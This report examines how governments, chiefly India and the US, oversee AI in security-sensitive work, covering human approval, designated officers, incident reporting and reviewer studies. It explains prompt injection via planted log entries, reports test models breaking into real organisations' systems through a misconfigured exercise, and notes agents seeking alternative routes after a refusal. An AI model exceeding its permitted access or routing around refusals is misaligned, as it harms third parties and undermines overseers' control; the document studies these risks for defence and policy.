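# Government use of AI in security-sensitive work: human oversight, designated officers and incident reporting

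## How governments use AI in security-sensitive work, and who sets the rules

Governments use artificial intelligence (AI) to look for flaws in their own software, sort warnings from network monitors, write code and summarise confidential papers. Much of this work is security-sensitive, meaning that an error or leak by an AI system could expose or damage protected data, networks or infrastructure. Most of the systems are language models, which produce text and code in response to written instructions. A model becomes part of an AI agent when it also takes actions with software tools, such as running commands or changing files.

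Most of the measures officials use to keep this work safe predate AI. A person checks the result, the system can access only what it needs, a named official is accountable for the system, someone reports what goes wrong, and an auditor reviews the records. India and the United States both apply versions of these measures to AI, through rules that differ widely in legal force.

### Three situations

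The best-documented recent case of AI used to defend government systems is at CERT-In, the Indian Computer Emergency Response Team, which receives cyber incident reports and issues security directions for the whole country. In early November 2026, sources at India's IT ministry said that CERT-In had gained access to Claude Mythos, a model that the US company Anthropic offers only to a small group of trusted organisations because it is skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws. The Free Press Journal's *India's Cybersecurity Agency CERT-In Gets Access To Anthropic's Claude Mythos* reports that the agency was about to start experimenting and would "slowly route" to the model whatever it wanted to test. The sources explained that "the cure should not be worse than the problem." According to the newspaper's summary, CERT-In works with limited datasets in an isolated environment, but that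 detail does not appear in the sources' reported remarks.

Indian agencies had waited months for access to Anthropic's Mythos model. In May, The Star's *Indian government, tech firms running tests for Mythos threat* (2026) quoted unnamed officials who described CERT-In tests of the Aadhaar national identity programme and government login systems. By July, CERT-In was running substitute models in a sandbox, a test environment closed off from live systems. *India Seeks Anthropic's Mythos AI for Cybersecurity Boost* (IANS, 2026) put these models at 60–70% of Mythos's capabilities, but the figure is hard to interpret without knowing the test behind it. The main obstacle to access was US export restrictions. *Unified Command To Tackle AI Threats* (Aryan, 2026) reported that Indian agencies had briefly used Anthropic's newest models before those restrictions cut off foreign users.

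The caution makes sense because a model that finds a hole in a login system also creates a description of it. Anyone who obtains that description could use it to attack the system before the hole is repaired.

Everyday use of public chatbots can also expose confidential files. An official who pastes a draft policy note into a chatbot to shorten it sends the note to a company's servers, possibly in another country, and may not see this as a security matter. Reuters reported in February 2025 that India's finance ministry had told its staff the previous month to avoid ChatGPT, DeepSeek and similar tools on office computers and devices because of the risk to confidential government documents.

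The third situation is AI agents with access to government networks, for which there are fewer public examples. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US gov systems* reported the flaws in June 2026, with the caveat that it was unclear whether anyone could exploit them immediately. This case falls between testing a system and operating inside it. To find flaws in a classified system, a model needs either a copy of its code or a connection to it. A model with only a copy can be wrong about the code, but one with a connection and tools can also change the system.

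### What can go wrong

The same four failures can occur in all three situations, but they look different in each.

| Failure | AI that defends systems | Tools that handle confidential files | Agents with network access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked data | A list of unrepaired flaws reaches an attacker | A confidential file ends up on an outside company's servers | The agent copies passwords into a log that many people can read |
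| Manipulated inputs | An attacker hides instructions in the code under test | A planted sentence in an incoming letter alters the summary | A planted log entry steers the agent away from a break-in |
| Wrong output acted upon | Staff repair a harmless part and leave the real flaw open | An official decides on the basis of a summary that omits an objection | The agent disconnects a healthy server |
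| Actions beyond what was permitted | A test spills over into a live system | The tool opens files that its user has no right to see | The agent changes settings that nobody asked it to touch |

A language model receives both its instructions and its working material as text, and it cannot reliably distinguish between them. An attacker who manipulates the material by inserting a sentence can therefore sometimes get the model to follow it as an instruction. Security researchers call this technique prompt injection. Network defence is especially exposed to it because attackers write some of the text that defenders' tools process, such as the names of uploaded files, email subject lines and login form entries.

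A wrong output does damage only when someone or something acts on it. People often accept a machine's output and act on it even when other available information shows it is wrong, a tendency psychologists call automation bias.

The clearest example of AI going beyond what was permitted comes from a company's own tests rather than from a government. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into live systems at three organisations during hacking exercises, according to Prokerala's *Anthropic discloses AI testing security lapse as Claude accessed real-world systems* (2026). The models had to retrieve hidden information from simulated networks and were told in writing that the environment had no internet connection, but an outside partner had misconfigured it and left the connection open. The models treated the real systems as part of the exercise and got in through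 weak passwords, exposed credentials and services that required no login. Anthropic found the incidents only when it reviewed more than 141,000 test runs. One newer research model stopped after recognising that it had reached real systems.

On 15 October, CERT-In warned about AI agents that had strayed out of companies' safety tests and others that criminals were running. Both had exploited old, well-known security gaps, according to Hindustan Times' *The two kinds of AI attacker CERT-In flagged* (2026). None of the methods was sophisticated, which matters for governments with old networks.

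### The measures and the failures they address

Human review can mean having a human in the loop, where a person must approve an AI system's action before it takes effect, or a human on the loop, where the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. Under either arrangement, a reviewer who notices a wrong output or an action outside the system's permission can stop it, but cannot recall a confidential file that an official has already sent to an outside server.

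The main protection against leaks is to limit access by deciding in advance which tools officials may use and which data and machines those tools can reach. These limits also contain an agent that misunderstands its task. In the Anthropic tests, the models had been told that there was no internet connection, but a working block on the connection would have protected the three organisations regardless of the models' instructions.

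Some failures happen because nobody is responsible for acting on a warning. Governments respond by appointing a designated officer, a named official with a defined duty for an organisation's AI use or security. In Indian administration, a nodal officer is the official a body names as its contact and coordinator on one subject. Each US federal agency must name a Chief AI Officer to lead its adoption and governance of AI. Organisations in both countries also have chief information security officers (CISOs), who are in charge of information security generally and whose work overlaps with that of the newer posts.

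Incident reporting is meant to prevent the same failure from harming others and to bring in help while the damage is still spreading, though it does little for the first victim. An AI security incident occurs when an AI system is attacked, leaks data or acts outside its permission in a way that harms or endangers security. The reporting deadline is the time allowed for reporting an incident to an authority, counted from a defined starting event, usually detection.

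Audits are meant to find failures that nobody noticed and safeguards that were written down but never put into practice. Auditors need records, such as logs of what a system did. In the United States, they can also use an agency's AI use case inventory, a list of its AI uses that the agency must update every year and mostly publish. If an agency lets a system run without a required safeguard, it records that decision in a waiver, which auditors can question.

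### Kinds of rule, and who can enforce them

Whether a ministry has to take any of these measures depends on the kind of document that asks for them.

India has no standalone AI law (Narayanan, Gupta and Sakarya, 2026, in *Cybersecurity 2026*), and its AI Governance Guidelines of November 2025 are a policy framework rather than a law. The strongest legal basis for rules on AI security is therefore the older Information Technology Act, 2000, particularly section 70B, which makes CERT-In the national agency for incident response.

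Section 70B(6) also lets CERT-In demand information from, and issue legally binding directions to, "service providers, intermediaries, data centres, body corporate and any other person". CERT-In (2022) used this power to issue its Directions of 28 April 2022, which require organisations to report cyber incidents within six hours of noticing them. Disobeying a direction is a crime that carries up to a year in prison, a fine or both. The copy of the section on the legal site Lawgist gives the maximum fine as one crore (10 million) rupees and marks the figure as an amendment, while older copies give one lakh (100,000) rupees.

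A court can hear a case under the penalty clause only if an officer authorised by CERT-In files a complaint, so the agency controls whether a prosecution begins. However, *Mapping India's Cybersecurity Administration in 2025* (Bharadwaj, 2025) describes the agency as having no enforcement or investigative functions. The 2022 Directions expressly cover government organisations, as Hunton's *India to Require Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Within Six Hours* points out, but the penalty clause does not mention them, so a prosecutor would have to argue that a ministry is a "person". For public bodies, pressure from within government looks like the more realistic sanction.

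A guideline is weaker than a direction. Section 70B lists issuing guidelines and advisories among CERT-In's functions, but the criminal penalty applies only to failing to supply information or obey a direction under sub-section (6). CERT-In's *Advisories* page also lists the section 70B Directions separately from the agency's guidelines and technical documents. Public discussion tends to blur this difference. *India fortifies cyber defences against AI-driven threats, says MoS Jitin Prasada* (ANI, 2026) reports that a minister's reply to parliament in July 2026 described June guidelines "requiring" equipment makers to adopt AI-assisted security testing. A CERT-In document that appears to be the same guidelines describes its contents as "guidelines / recommendations".

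Under CERT-In's AI audit guidelines of November 2026, government and private bodies "must" report AI-related incidents within six hours, according to *Cert-In calls for AI security audits, six-hour incident reporting by firms* (Aryan, 2026). *Cert-In issues AI security audit guidelines, sets 4-tier risk framework* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that the guidelines specify no legal basis, starting date or consequence for ignoring them. Some of the requirements may still be binding, because incidents that fall under the 2022 Directions already have a six-hour deadline. Duties that appear only in the guidelines have no such backing.

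Guidelines can gain force when someone with authority over a group adopts them. Government bodies usually do this through internal circulars, which are instructions to their own staff that managers enforce through ordinary discipline. For example, a July 2024 circular on the Bureau of Indian Standards website carries CERT-In's *Guidelines on Information Security Practices for Government Entities*. The finance ministry's instruction on chatbots was also internal and applied only to its employees.

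The United States relies heavily on executive memoranda, which are written instructions that federal agencies must follow. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees agencies' spending and management for the President, issued one on AI in 2025. It requires minimum safeguards for high-impact AI, the federal category for AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on rights or safety. OMB can press agencies to comply because it reviews their budgets and can demand reports and plans from them. The public generally cannot enforce a memorandum in court, and a later administration can replace it without Congress's approval. Compared with India's 2022 Directions, the 2025 memorandum is much more specific about AI but applies only to the government's own agencies.

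### Who decides in India

In the United States, OMB is the first place to look for general rules on civilian agencies' use of AI. In India, responsibilities are more spread out. A September 2024 amendment to the rules that divide work among ministries gave cybersecurity to the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY), CERT-In's parent ministry. According to Bharadwaj, it also gave cyber crime to the home ministry, telecom network security to the telecommunications department and overall coordination to the National Security Council Secretariat. A separate centre protects critical information infrastructure, and the National Informatics Centre, also under MeitY, handles incidents on government websites and portals.

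India has had a body to coordinate AI policy, the AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG), since April 2026. It brings together ministers and senior officials under the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, and an expert committee advises it. The group's members include a representative of the National Security Council Secretariat, according to IAPP's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*. The group can issue guidelines and study whether the law needs to change, while sector regulators keep their own roles, according to IndiaAI's *Government of India Constitutes AI Governance and Economic Group*.

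One task of India's AI governance body is to sort AI uses into "deploy", "pilot" and "defer". Rediff's *India Forms AI Governance Body Led by Ashwini Vaishnaw* lists four criteria, which are data availability, skills, legal frameworks and the capacity for labour adjustment. Security is not one of them, so a use could meet all four and still be unsafe to connect to a government network.

In July 2026, unnamed officials told Aryan that the government was likely to create a unified command centre under MeitY for AI-related cyber threats. The centre would coordinate central and state departments and ensure they put security measures in place on time. Its members would probably come from government, universities and leading AI companies, and it would probably get its powers from a new AI law that the ministry was preparing.

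That legislation has no firm date. Vaishnaw said on 8 October that a consultation paper on AI rules would appear within a month. It had not appeared by 6 December, and the ministry was citing developments in advanced AI models as the reason, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026). The Free Press Journal reported that ministry sources have meanwhile encouraged regulators of critical sectors to go ahead with their own norms, because "if MeitY gets tight, it affects everyone". This lets telecom or power regulators set stricter rules where the danger is greater, but it does less for ordinary ministries, which have no sector regulator above them.

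### A ministry and its agent

Suppose such a ministry runs an AI agent on its internal network. Monitoring software produces 1,000 alerts a day, or about one every 86 seconds. An alert is an automatic notice that something looks unusual, such as a login at three in the morning or a laptop contacting an unfamiliar server. The agent reads each alert with the related log entries and sorts it by how serious it seems.

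AI can also act, either by isolating a machine (cutting it off from the network until someone reconnects it) or by applying a patch (a software update that closes a known flaw). Isolation is fairly easy to undo, but it interrupts the work of whoever uses the machine and, if the machine is a server behind a public service, the service as well. A patch may break other programs that depended on the old version, and reversing it can take longer.

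Although the ministry is invented, the pressure to automate is real. In May 2026, CERT-In issued guidance to patch critical flaws in internet-exposed systems within 12 hours where "feasible" (The Hacker News, 2026). To help the ministry patch that quickly, the agent would have to read logs that contain staff names, machine addresses and sometimes fragments of confidential documents. It would also need enough access to change the machines it protects. The ministry has not yet decided which changes require a person's approval.

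## What a human oversight requirement asks for

Officials use the phrase "human oversight" for at least four arrangements, and the ministry has to choose among them for each action its agent takes. The arrangements differ mainly in when a person reviews the action and what happens if that person does nothing.

Prior approval puts a human in the loop, so the agent does not act if nobody answers its request. Live supervision puts a human on the loop, and the agent's action stands unless someone steps in. With sample review, someone checks part of the agent's finished work, such as 100 of the previous day's alerts. A single error may have caused damage by then, but staff can spot a recurring mistake and correct the agent.

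A rule that a named person takes the final decision establishes who is accountable for the outcome, but not when that person must review the case or what they must examine. In India's rural employment scheme, an example from outside security, software will flag possible irregularities and analyse trends but will not approve or reject projects by itself, according to Hindustan Times' *AI to drive planning, audits, fraud detection under VB-G RAM G* (2026). A proposal for village works can wait until an official has read it, but an intruder can keep moving through a network while an official reviews the evidence.

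For the ministry's agent, the four arrangements would look like this:

| | Sorting an alert | Isolating a machine | Applying a patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior approval | An analyst confirms each ranking before the agent closes the alert or passes it on | The machine stays connected until an analyst agrees | The agent prepares the patch and an administrator releases it |
| Live supervision | An analyst watches the queue and can change any ranking | The agent disconnects the machine and an analyst can reconnect it | The agent patches machines in batches and an administrator can halt it |
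| Sample review | Staff re-examine some of the alerts that the agent closed | Staff look through last week's isolations for mistakes | Staff check some of the patched machines for broken programs |
| Named decision-maker | One officer answers for what the agent may close | One officer decides whether the machine stays off | One officer signs for the change |

Sorting alerts can let a break-in continue, even though it changes no machine and looks like the safest of the three tasks. An alert that the agent ranks as trivial may never reach a person, and then nobody notices the decision.

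The term "final decision" can be interpreted loosely when an agent isolates a device. If the agent disconnects a laptop at 3 a.m. and the responsible officer confirms this at 9 a.m., the officer has made the final decision in the sense of the last one, but the agent's decision was the only one in force for six hours.

### Which arrangement the rules require

Governments rarely specify which of these arrangements they mean. Of the main American, European, Indian and Irish texts, only the American one currently imposes a binding and detailed duty on public bodies.

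OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), known as M-25-21, replaced a memorandum from the previous administration. OMB issued M-25-21 on 3 April 2025 and gave agencies 365 days to document seven minimum practices for high-impact AI. An agency must safely stop any high-impact use that does not comply, unless its Chief AI Officer has granted a waiver. The memorandum does not cover AI that forms part of a national security system.

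OMB defines AI as high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a "legal, material, binding, or significant effect" on any of six things:

- civil rights, civil liberties or privacy
- access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment and other programmes
- access to critical government resources or services
- human health and safety
- critical infrastructure or public safety
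- strategic assets or resources, including information that the government has marked as sensitive or classified

An agency cannot avoid the high-impact label by adding a person who approves the output, because OMB allows a high-impact finding "whether there is or is not human oversight". But the label also depends on whether the output is a "principal basis" for the decision, so how the analyst uses it can still matter. The agent's ranking may be a minor input if the analyst investigates the alert independently, but it is the principal basis if the analyst reads only the agent's summary and clicks "approve", even if the procedure manual describes it differently.

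If the ministry were a US agency, whether its agent counted as high-impact could depend on which machines the agent can reach. OMB presumes that 15 categories of use are high-impact, but routine network defence is not listed among them. The nearest categories are safety-critical functions of critical infrastructure and the security of government facilities. The agency would therefore have to use the general definition. Isolating the server behind a benefits website could significantly affect access to a critical service, while isolating one clerk's laptop probably would not.

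The seven practices are testing before deployment, an impact assessment, continuing monitoring, training and assessment of operators, human oversight, human review or appeal for affected people, and a way for users and the public to give feedback. For human oversight, agencies must ensure "human oversight, intervention, and accountability suitable for high-impact use cases", with a fail-safe where practicable.

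This wording does not require prior approval. In a footnote, OMB accepts that waiting for a person would be impracticable when, for example, a safety mechanism has to act immediately to prevent harm. The agency must still determine who oversees the mechanism and who is accountable for it. OMB also requires the person who accepts the risk to sign the impact assessment. This resembles the rule requiring a named decision-maker, but the person signs for the whole use of the system and may never see an individual isolation.

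The European Union's rule comes closest to live supervision. Under Article 14 of the AI Act, developers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. These overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, notice anomalies, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it safely with a button or similar control. The article requires prior approval only for certain systems that identify people from biometric data such as faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though EU or national law can lift this requirement for police, migration, border and asylum work.

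Article 14 is law, but it does not yet apply. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved the starting date for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to National Law Review. For high-risk AI built into regulated products, the starting date is 2 August 2028. Even once it applies, the article may not cover an agent like the ministry's. Critical infrastructure is one of the high-risk areas, but Recital 55 of the Act excludes components used only for cybersecurity.

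India's most direct statement on the subject is a recommendation from Parliament's standing committee on personnel, public grievances, law and justice. In its 2026 report on the budget of the Department of Personnel and Training, the committee urged the department to lead work on a government-wide AI framework. According to Deccan Herald, the committee said the framework should include proper records of AI-assisted actions and "retain final decision-making authority with designated human officers". No ministry has to follow the recommendation until the government turns it into an instruction or a law.

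The committee was examining personnel administration, where AI tools help draft recruitment rules and send alerts about staff postings. A final decision suits a file that moves from desk to desk better than it suits a network agent, and the quoted recommendation does not specify whether an officer must decide before the agent acts.

CERT-In's *Blueprint for Reducing Exposure and Defending against AI-Assisted Vulnerabilities Exploitation* (2026) is also non-binding, but it is more useful for the ministry's purposes. CERT-In recommends "human approval for critical actions" and, for autonomous systems, defined limits, override controls and emergency shutdown. This combines prior approval for some actions with live supervision for the rest, but CERT-In does not define a critical action.

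Ireland relies on guidance too. Ministers launched the *Guidelines for the Responsible Use of AI in the Public Service* in May 2025 with the aim of "firmly placing the human in the process". The guidelines recommend human oversight and will change as the technology does, according to the Law Society Gazette's *State use of AI to retain human oversight* (2025). Their firmest wording is that someone in the organisation "must remain accountable for each component of the AI lifecycle", as quoted in Sheehan's *Public service Guidelines on the use of AI focus on innovation* (2025). This is again closest to the rule of a named decision-maker.

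The Irish guidelines have some administrative weight, because the government had earlier instructed that all AI tools in the public service should comply with seven requirements, the first of which is "human agency and oversight". A manager could reasonably treat that as an order, though it would be hard to say what would count as disobeying it.

### Nobody has to test the overseers

A ministry could adopt any of these texts and still not know whether its reviewers stop bad actions. OMB comes closest to requiring a test of this. It requires agencies to test the AI before deployment in a way that reflects expected real-world outcomes, and to periodically train and assess the people who operate it. But an agency could meet the training and assessment requirement with a quiz at the end of a course, because OMB does not tell agencies to measure how many wrong outputs their operators catch.

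The word "effectively" in Article 14 suggests that oversight will be judged by its results, but the article gives no way to measure them. It also requires that overseers be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines the legal implications of naming this psychological tendency in a statute. One difficulty is that people can know about a bias and still have it. An inspector can much more easily check whether the developer included a warning in the manual than whether the warning changed anyone's decisions.

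In India, auditors could later examine the records that the parliamentary committee wants. CERT-In recommends testing AI systems with hostile inputs and reviewing the quality of alerts, but these steps test the technology rather than the people who approve its actions.

The Irish guidelines require a public body to have a contingency plan that it can activate at short notice if a new AI system does not perform as expected, Sheehan reports. The ministry could easily turn this into a test by switching off its agent on an ordinary working day and seeing whether its analysts cope.

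Managers could test the analysts who review isolation proposals by adding 20 unjustified ones to the approval queue over a month and counting how many the analysts reject. They would need to block the planted proposals from taking effect. They would also need to count how many justified proposals the same analysts reject, because an analyst who rejects everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

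### What a reviewer needs

The case for human oversight depends on four premises:

1. The reviewer has the information needed to tell a right action from a wrong one.
2. The reviewer has the skill to use that information.
3. The reviewer has enough time.
4. The reviewer has the authority to overrule the system.

If all four conditions hold, a person should stop many of the wrong actions an agent would otherwise take, but if any one fails, the ministry's approval step may do little more than add delay.

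Reviewers often lack the information they need without realizing it. Suppose the agent proposes to isolate a laptop and gives the analyst a clear three-line explanation. From that explanation alone, the analyst can judge whether the agent's account is coherent, but not whether it is true. If an attacker has misled the agent with a planted log entry, the explanation will mislead the analyst too. The analyst needs the original log entries and preferably a second source, such as a phone call to the laptop's user. For a patch, even the full logs do not show whether an old payroll program will still run afterwards, so an administrator has to test the patch on a copy of the system.

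Skill depends partly on training, and OMB wants that training to be specific to the system in use. A reviewer has to understand both networks and the agent's typical mistakes, and does not gain either kind of knowledge by being appointed a "designated human officer". A newly installed agent also has no record of mistakes for the reviewer to learn from.

In a hierarchical ministry, the person with the skill to oversee an AI agent may not have the authority to act. The analyst on duty can read the agent's logs but may not be allowed to take a public website offline. A senior officer can, but may have to rely on the analyst's summary of the agent's own summary.

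Authority is the premise that rule-makers address best. Article 14 covers the power to disregard, override and reverse an output, and the Indian committee wants to reserve the final decision for officers. Formal authority can still be risky to use. An analyst who wrongly rejects a proposal to isolate a machine has personally let an attacker through, while one who approves a needless isolation has followed the system's advice. Unless managers treat both mistakes fairly, analysts have a reason to agree with the agent.

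A reviewer who has all four things may still accept a wrong output because of automation bias. Experiments are needed to find out whether this happens often, but simple arithmetic can show whether the ministry has enough time for review.

### 108 seconds for each alert

Suppose the ministry employs five analysts to review its 1,000 daily alerts, and each spends six hours a day on them. Together they have 30 hours, or 108 seconds per alert. In that time an analyst has to open the alert, read the log entries, compare them with the agent's ranking and decide. If the ministry copied the EU's two-person check for biometric matches, each person would have 54 seconds.

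A familiar false alarm from a printer may take only ten seconds to check. But if a proper check takes ten minutes on average, the five analysts can check 180 of the 1,000 daily alerts, or 18%. Checking all of them would take 28 analysts.

These figures are also optimistic, because they assume that all five analysts work every day and that alerts arrive evenly. Thirty analyst-hours over a 24-hour day amount to an average of 1.25 people on duty, and an attack that sets off 200 alerts in ten minutes will overwhelm them.

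The agent could shorten each check, perhaps from ten minutes to three, by summarising the logs well. This would save the ministry time, but the reviewer would depend more on the agent's account and lose some of the independent information that makes a review worthwhile.

Prior approval for every ranking is therefore unrealistic, but the ministry can use the same 1,800 minutes much more effectively by dividing them by task. If the agent proposes 20 isolations a day, reviewing each for half an hour takes 600 minutes. The remaining 1,200 minutes are enough to check 120 of the other 980 alerts, or about 12%, at ten minutes each.

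If the agent has wrongly dismissed ten of the 980 alerts, a random sample of 120 has about a 73% chance of including at least one of them. Within a few days, the analysts would very probably find the problem, provided they recognise it when they see it. But any particular break-in among those ten has only a 12% chance of being in that day's sample. Sample review is therefore a reasonable way to measure the agent's performance but a weak defence against a single attack. Analysts could improve the odds by sampling more heavily from alerts about important machines.

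### The 12-hour guidance

Attackers who use AI also put reviewers under time pressure. The 12-hour guidance in CERT-In's blueprint of 25 May 2026 is narrower and less strict than the patching requirement The Hacker News described.

The 12-hour figure applies to flaws that attackers are already known to exploit, on internet-facing systems and an organisation's most valuable ("crown-jewel") systems. CERT-In calls for "immediate containment" of such flaws and expects organisations to "patch, mitigate, or remove exposure within 12 hours where feasible". So a ministry can meet the target without installing the patch, for instance by cutting off outside access to the affected system. The target is one day for other critical flaws in externally exposed systems, three days for critical flaws in high-value internal systems, and five days for high-severity flaws.

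CERT-In labels all these timelines "indicative". The law firm Khaitan & Co concludes that the blueprint is not binding, and JSA's *Indian Computer Emergency Response Team issues blueprint for reducing exposure* (2026) treats it as guidance. Both firms see it as a sign of what regulators may come to expect. A ministry that took 14 hours would not break the law by missing the target, but it might have to explain the delay after a break-in.

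Twelve hours is usually long enough for a person to review a patch. The review might take half an hour, though testing the patch may take longer. The larger problem is that the administrator may be off duty. If a warning arrives at 7 p.m., the 12 hours run out at 7 a.m., two hours before an office that opens at 9. If it arrives at 7 p.m. on a Friday, the administrator doesn't see it until Monday morning, 62 hours later. The ministry can solve much of this by paying someone to be on call.

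Containment is harder to reconcile with prior approval, because a break-in can spread in the minutes it takes to get approval. CERT-In's advice on automation lists both the isolation of machines and "approval-based automation", but does not specify whether isolation needs approval. It also does not define "critical actions", so each ministry has to decide whether disconnecting a laptop or a server is critical.

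### Approve in advance, or accept the delay

An agency could resolve the conflict by approving classes of reversible action in advance. For example, an officer could sign a rule that lets the agent isolate up to five staff laptops an hour, each for no more than two hours at a time, but no servers. The agent would notify the analyst on duty each time and would need prior approval for anything outside the rule. This fits OMB's example of the automated safety mechanism, where a person sets the conditions beforehand and remains accountable for the result.

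The officer can study such a rule for a week, so there is enough time for review. However, the officer approves the actions without knowing the cases in which the agent will take them. The word "reversible" can also mislead, since staff can reconnect a laptop in a minute but cannot undo a payment deadline that its user missed while it was disconnected.

An attacker who learned of the rule might plant log entries to make the agent disconnect healthy machines. The limit of five an hour would contain that damage, but it would also slow the agent during a real attack on 50 laptops. The ministry has to set the number without knowing which will happen.

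The alternative is to keep human approval for every action and accept the delay. An administrator usually makes a mistake on one machine at a time, whereas an agent can install a faulty patch on 500 machines before anyone notices. The ministry can also estimate the harm the delay causes and reduce it by hiring more people. The Irish guidelines give this view some support, since they say that in a business case for AI "the starting option should be do nothing", so those who want to automate have to show that it is worthwhile.

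This approach is weakest during a real attack, when every minute of waiting helps the attacker. It also depends on reviewers continuing to pay attention. An analyst who has approved 300 correct proposals in a row may approve the next one out of habit, which would delay the ministry's response without any real review of the proposal.

The ministry can use the two approaches for different actions by the agent. Advance approval suits isolating laptops, which happens often and is easy to undo, while individual approval suits patches, which are rarer and harder to reverse. CERT-In's wording even allows the ministry to use both for the same flaw. At night, the agent could cut an exposed server off from the internet under a rule an officer has already signed, which would remove the exposure well within 12 hours. An administrator could test the patch in the morning and decide whether to install it.

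The public would lose the service for a night. Someone senior therefore has to decide, before any attack, which services the ministry would rather switch off than leave exposed.

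## Whether human reviewers catch AI errors

A ministry that makes its AI agent wait for approval accepts a delay each time and benefits only when a reviewer stops a bad action. How often reviewers do so varies widely between experiments. In two experiments from August 2026, people who approved an AI agent's actions one by one stopped 14% of dangerous commands and 60% of actions that went beyond what the user had asked for.

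### Approving an agent's actions

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test of a coding agent that the company sells. In the test, 1,053 paid professional testers worked on a coding task without knowing what behaviour the study was measuring. Partway through each session, the study replaced the command in one ordinary permission prompt with a clearly dangerous one. Only 143 testers (14%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automatic checker blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%.

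Anthropic had a commercial reason to show that manual approval works badly, since it was announcing a replacement for it. The testers were also in a test environment and had little to lose. But the company's figures for real users look similar. They approve 97% of permission prompts, which alone proves little because most requests are harmless. The same users reject 39% of the plans the agent shows them before it starts. Some of that gap exists because people reject plans when they want something else, but it also suggests that they read plans and approve commands without reading them.

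Adding a person behind an automatic check may catch few of the errors the check misses. The checker missed 116 dangerous commands, and the testers stopped only six of them. Together, they would have blocked 89.6% of the dangerous commands, barely more than the checker alone.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports a study in which 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. The task needed 11 of these actions, and the other seven were overreach, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading the user's bank transactions. The 34 participants who decided on each action separately blocked 59.6% of the overreach and refused about 6% of the actions the task needed. Their refusal rates for overreach varied widely by action. About 79% refused to let the assistant post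 publicly that the user was travelling, but only 12% refused an unrequested phone call to the airport.

Yan's participants faced an unwanted action in seven of 18 prompts, while Anthropic's coding testers faced one in a session that could run past 50 prompts. The two groups also consisted of different people doing different work, so the rarity of unwanted actions may not explain the whole gap in results. A ministry's analysts, who see hundreds of routine alerts between real errors, are in a situation closer to that of Anthropic's testers.

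Yan also tested something close to the signed rule that would let the ministry's agent isolate laptops without asking. Another 35 participants set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action before the day began. They blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than people who decided on each action separately (95% confidence interval 8 to 32 points), although some of them joined after random assignment had ended. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then approved two-thirds of the overreach they were asked about. Only 15 of the 148 unwanted actions that went through ran automatically, so lax rules were not the main cause. If the ministry's rule refers most actions to the duty analyst, few decisions will have been made in advance.

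Approving actions one at a time has some problems that closer attention would not solve. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) deals with steps that are each allowed but together do something forbidden. Suppose the ministry's agent reads a confidential file, summarizes it, and adds the summary to a repair ticket that an outside contractor can open. An analyst asked to approve only the last step sees a routine ticket update. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) points out that agents look for another route after a refusal, so refusing a step may not prevent the forbidden result either.

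### Following wrong advice

Other experiments give people a recommendation and count how often they follow it when it is wrong. Research on human oversight predates today's AI agents. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) reviewed 41 policy documents and found that they assumed people could oversee algorithms. Most of the research he collected suggested otherwise. Police in London, for instance, judged facial recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they actually were. Judges in several US jurisdictions did depart from algorithmic advice, but often to detain people the algorithm had recommended releasing.

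Green argues that policies requiring human oversight fail to help and also do harm, because a nominal reviewer makes a faulty system look safe and takes the blame when it goes wrong. He proposes that agencies justify each algorithm in writing, with evidence that the planned human oversight works, and get public approval before using it.

Of recent experiments, *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) comes closest to testing security officials. It compared 236 future army officers, cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point, with 702 members of the public from nine countries, matched for age and university education. Each person had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, they then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer.

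In the easier rounds, where the picture alone was enough to answer the question, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials and the public did so in 9.0%. These figures understate the problem because they also count trials where the AI was right. Kahn and colleagues estimate that when the AI was wrong, the rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI.

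The cadets were no better than the public at accepting good advice. The paper counts correct advice as rejected in 44% of the cadets' trials and 45% of the public's. These figures are probably too high. The number of trials is about what it would be if every easy round with AI advice were included, and in that case people who already had the right answer and kept it would be counted as rejecting the advice.

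The cadets, whose training includes AI, were also much better than the public at the task itself. On a question with two possible answers, they were correct 77% of the time in practice, against 52% for the public. Kahn and colleagues adjust for this and still find a difference, though they accept that they cannot prove training caused it.

The public sample came from Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), a survey experiment with 9,000 adults. In that sample, automation bias followed a pattern like the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their grasp of it. If the pattern holds for analysts, a half-day introduction to AI could lead them to trust it more.

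*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) reports the European Commission's main experiment on the subject. The study examined hiring and lending decisions by 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Despite their professional experience, the participants followed an AI's advice equally often whether or not its makers had programmed it to be fair. The EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission unit that ran the study, concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

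Discrimination shows up as a pattern across many applicants, so a reviewer who assesses them one at a time may never see it. An agent that sorts alerts could have the same kind of fault. If it always ranks alerts from one type of server slightly too low, no individual ranking looks wrong.

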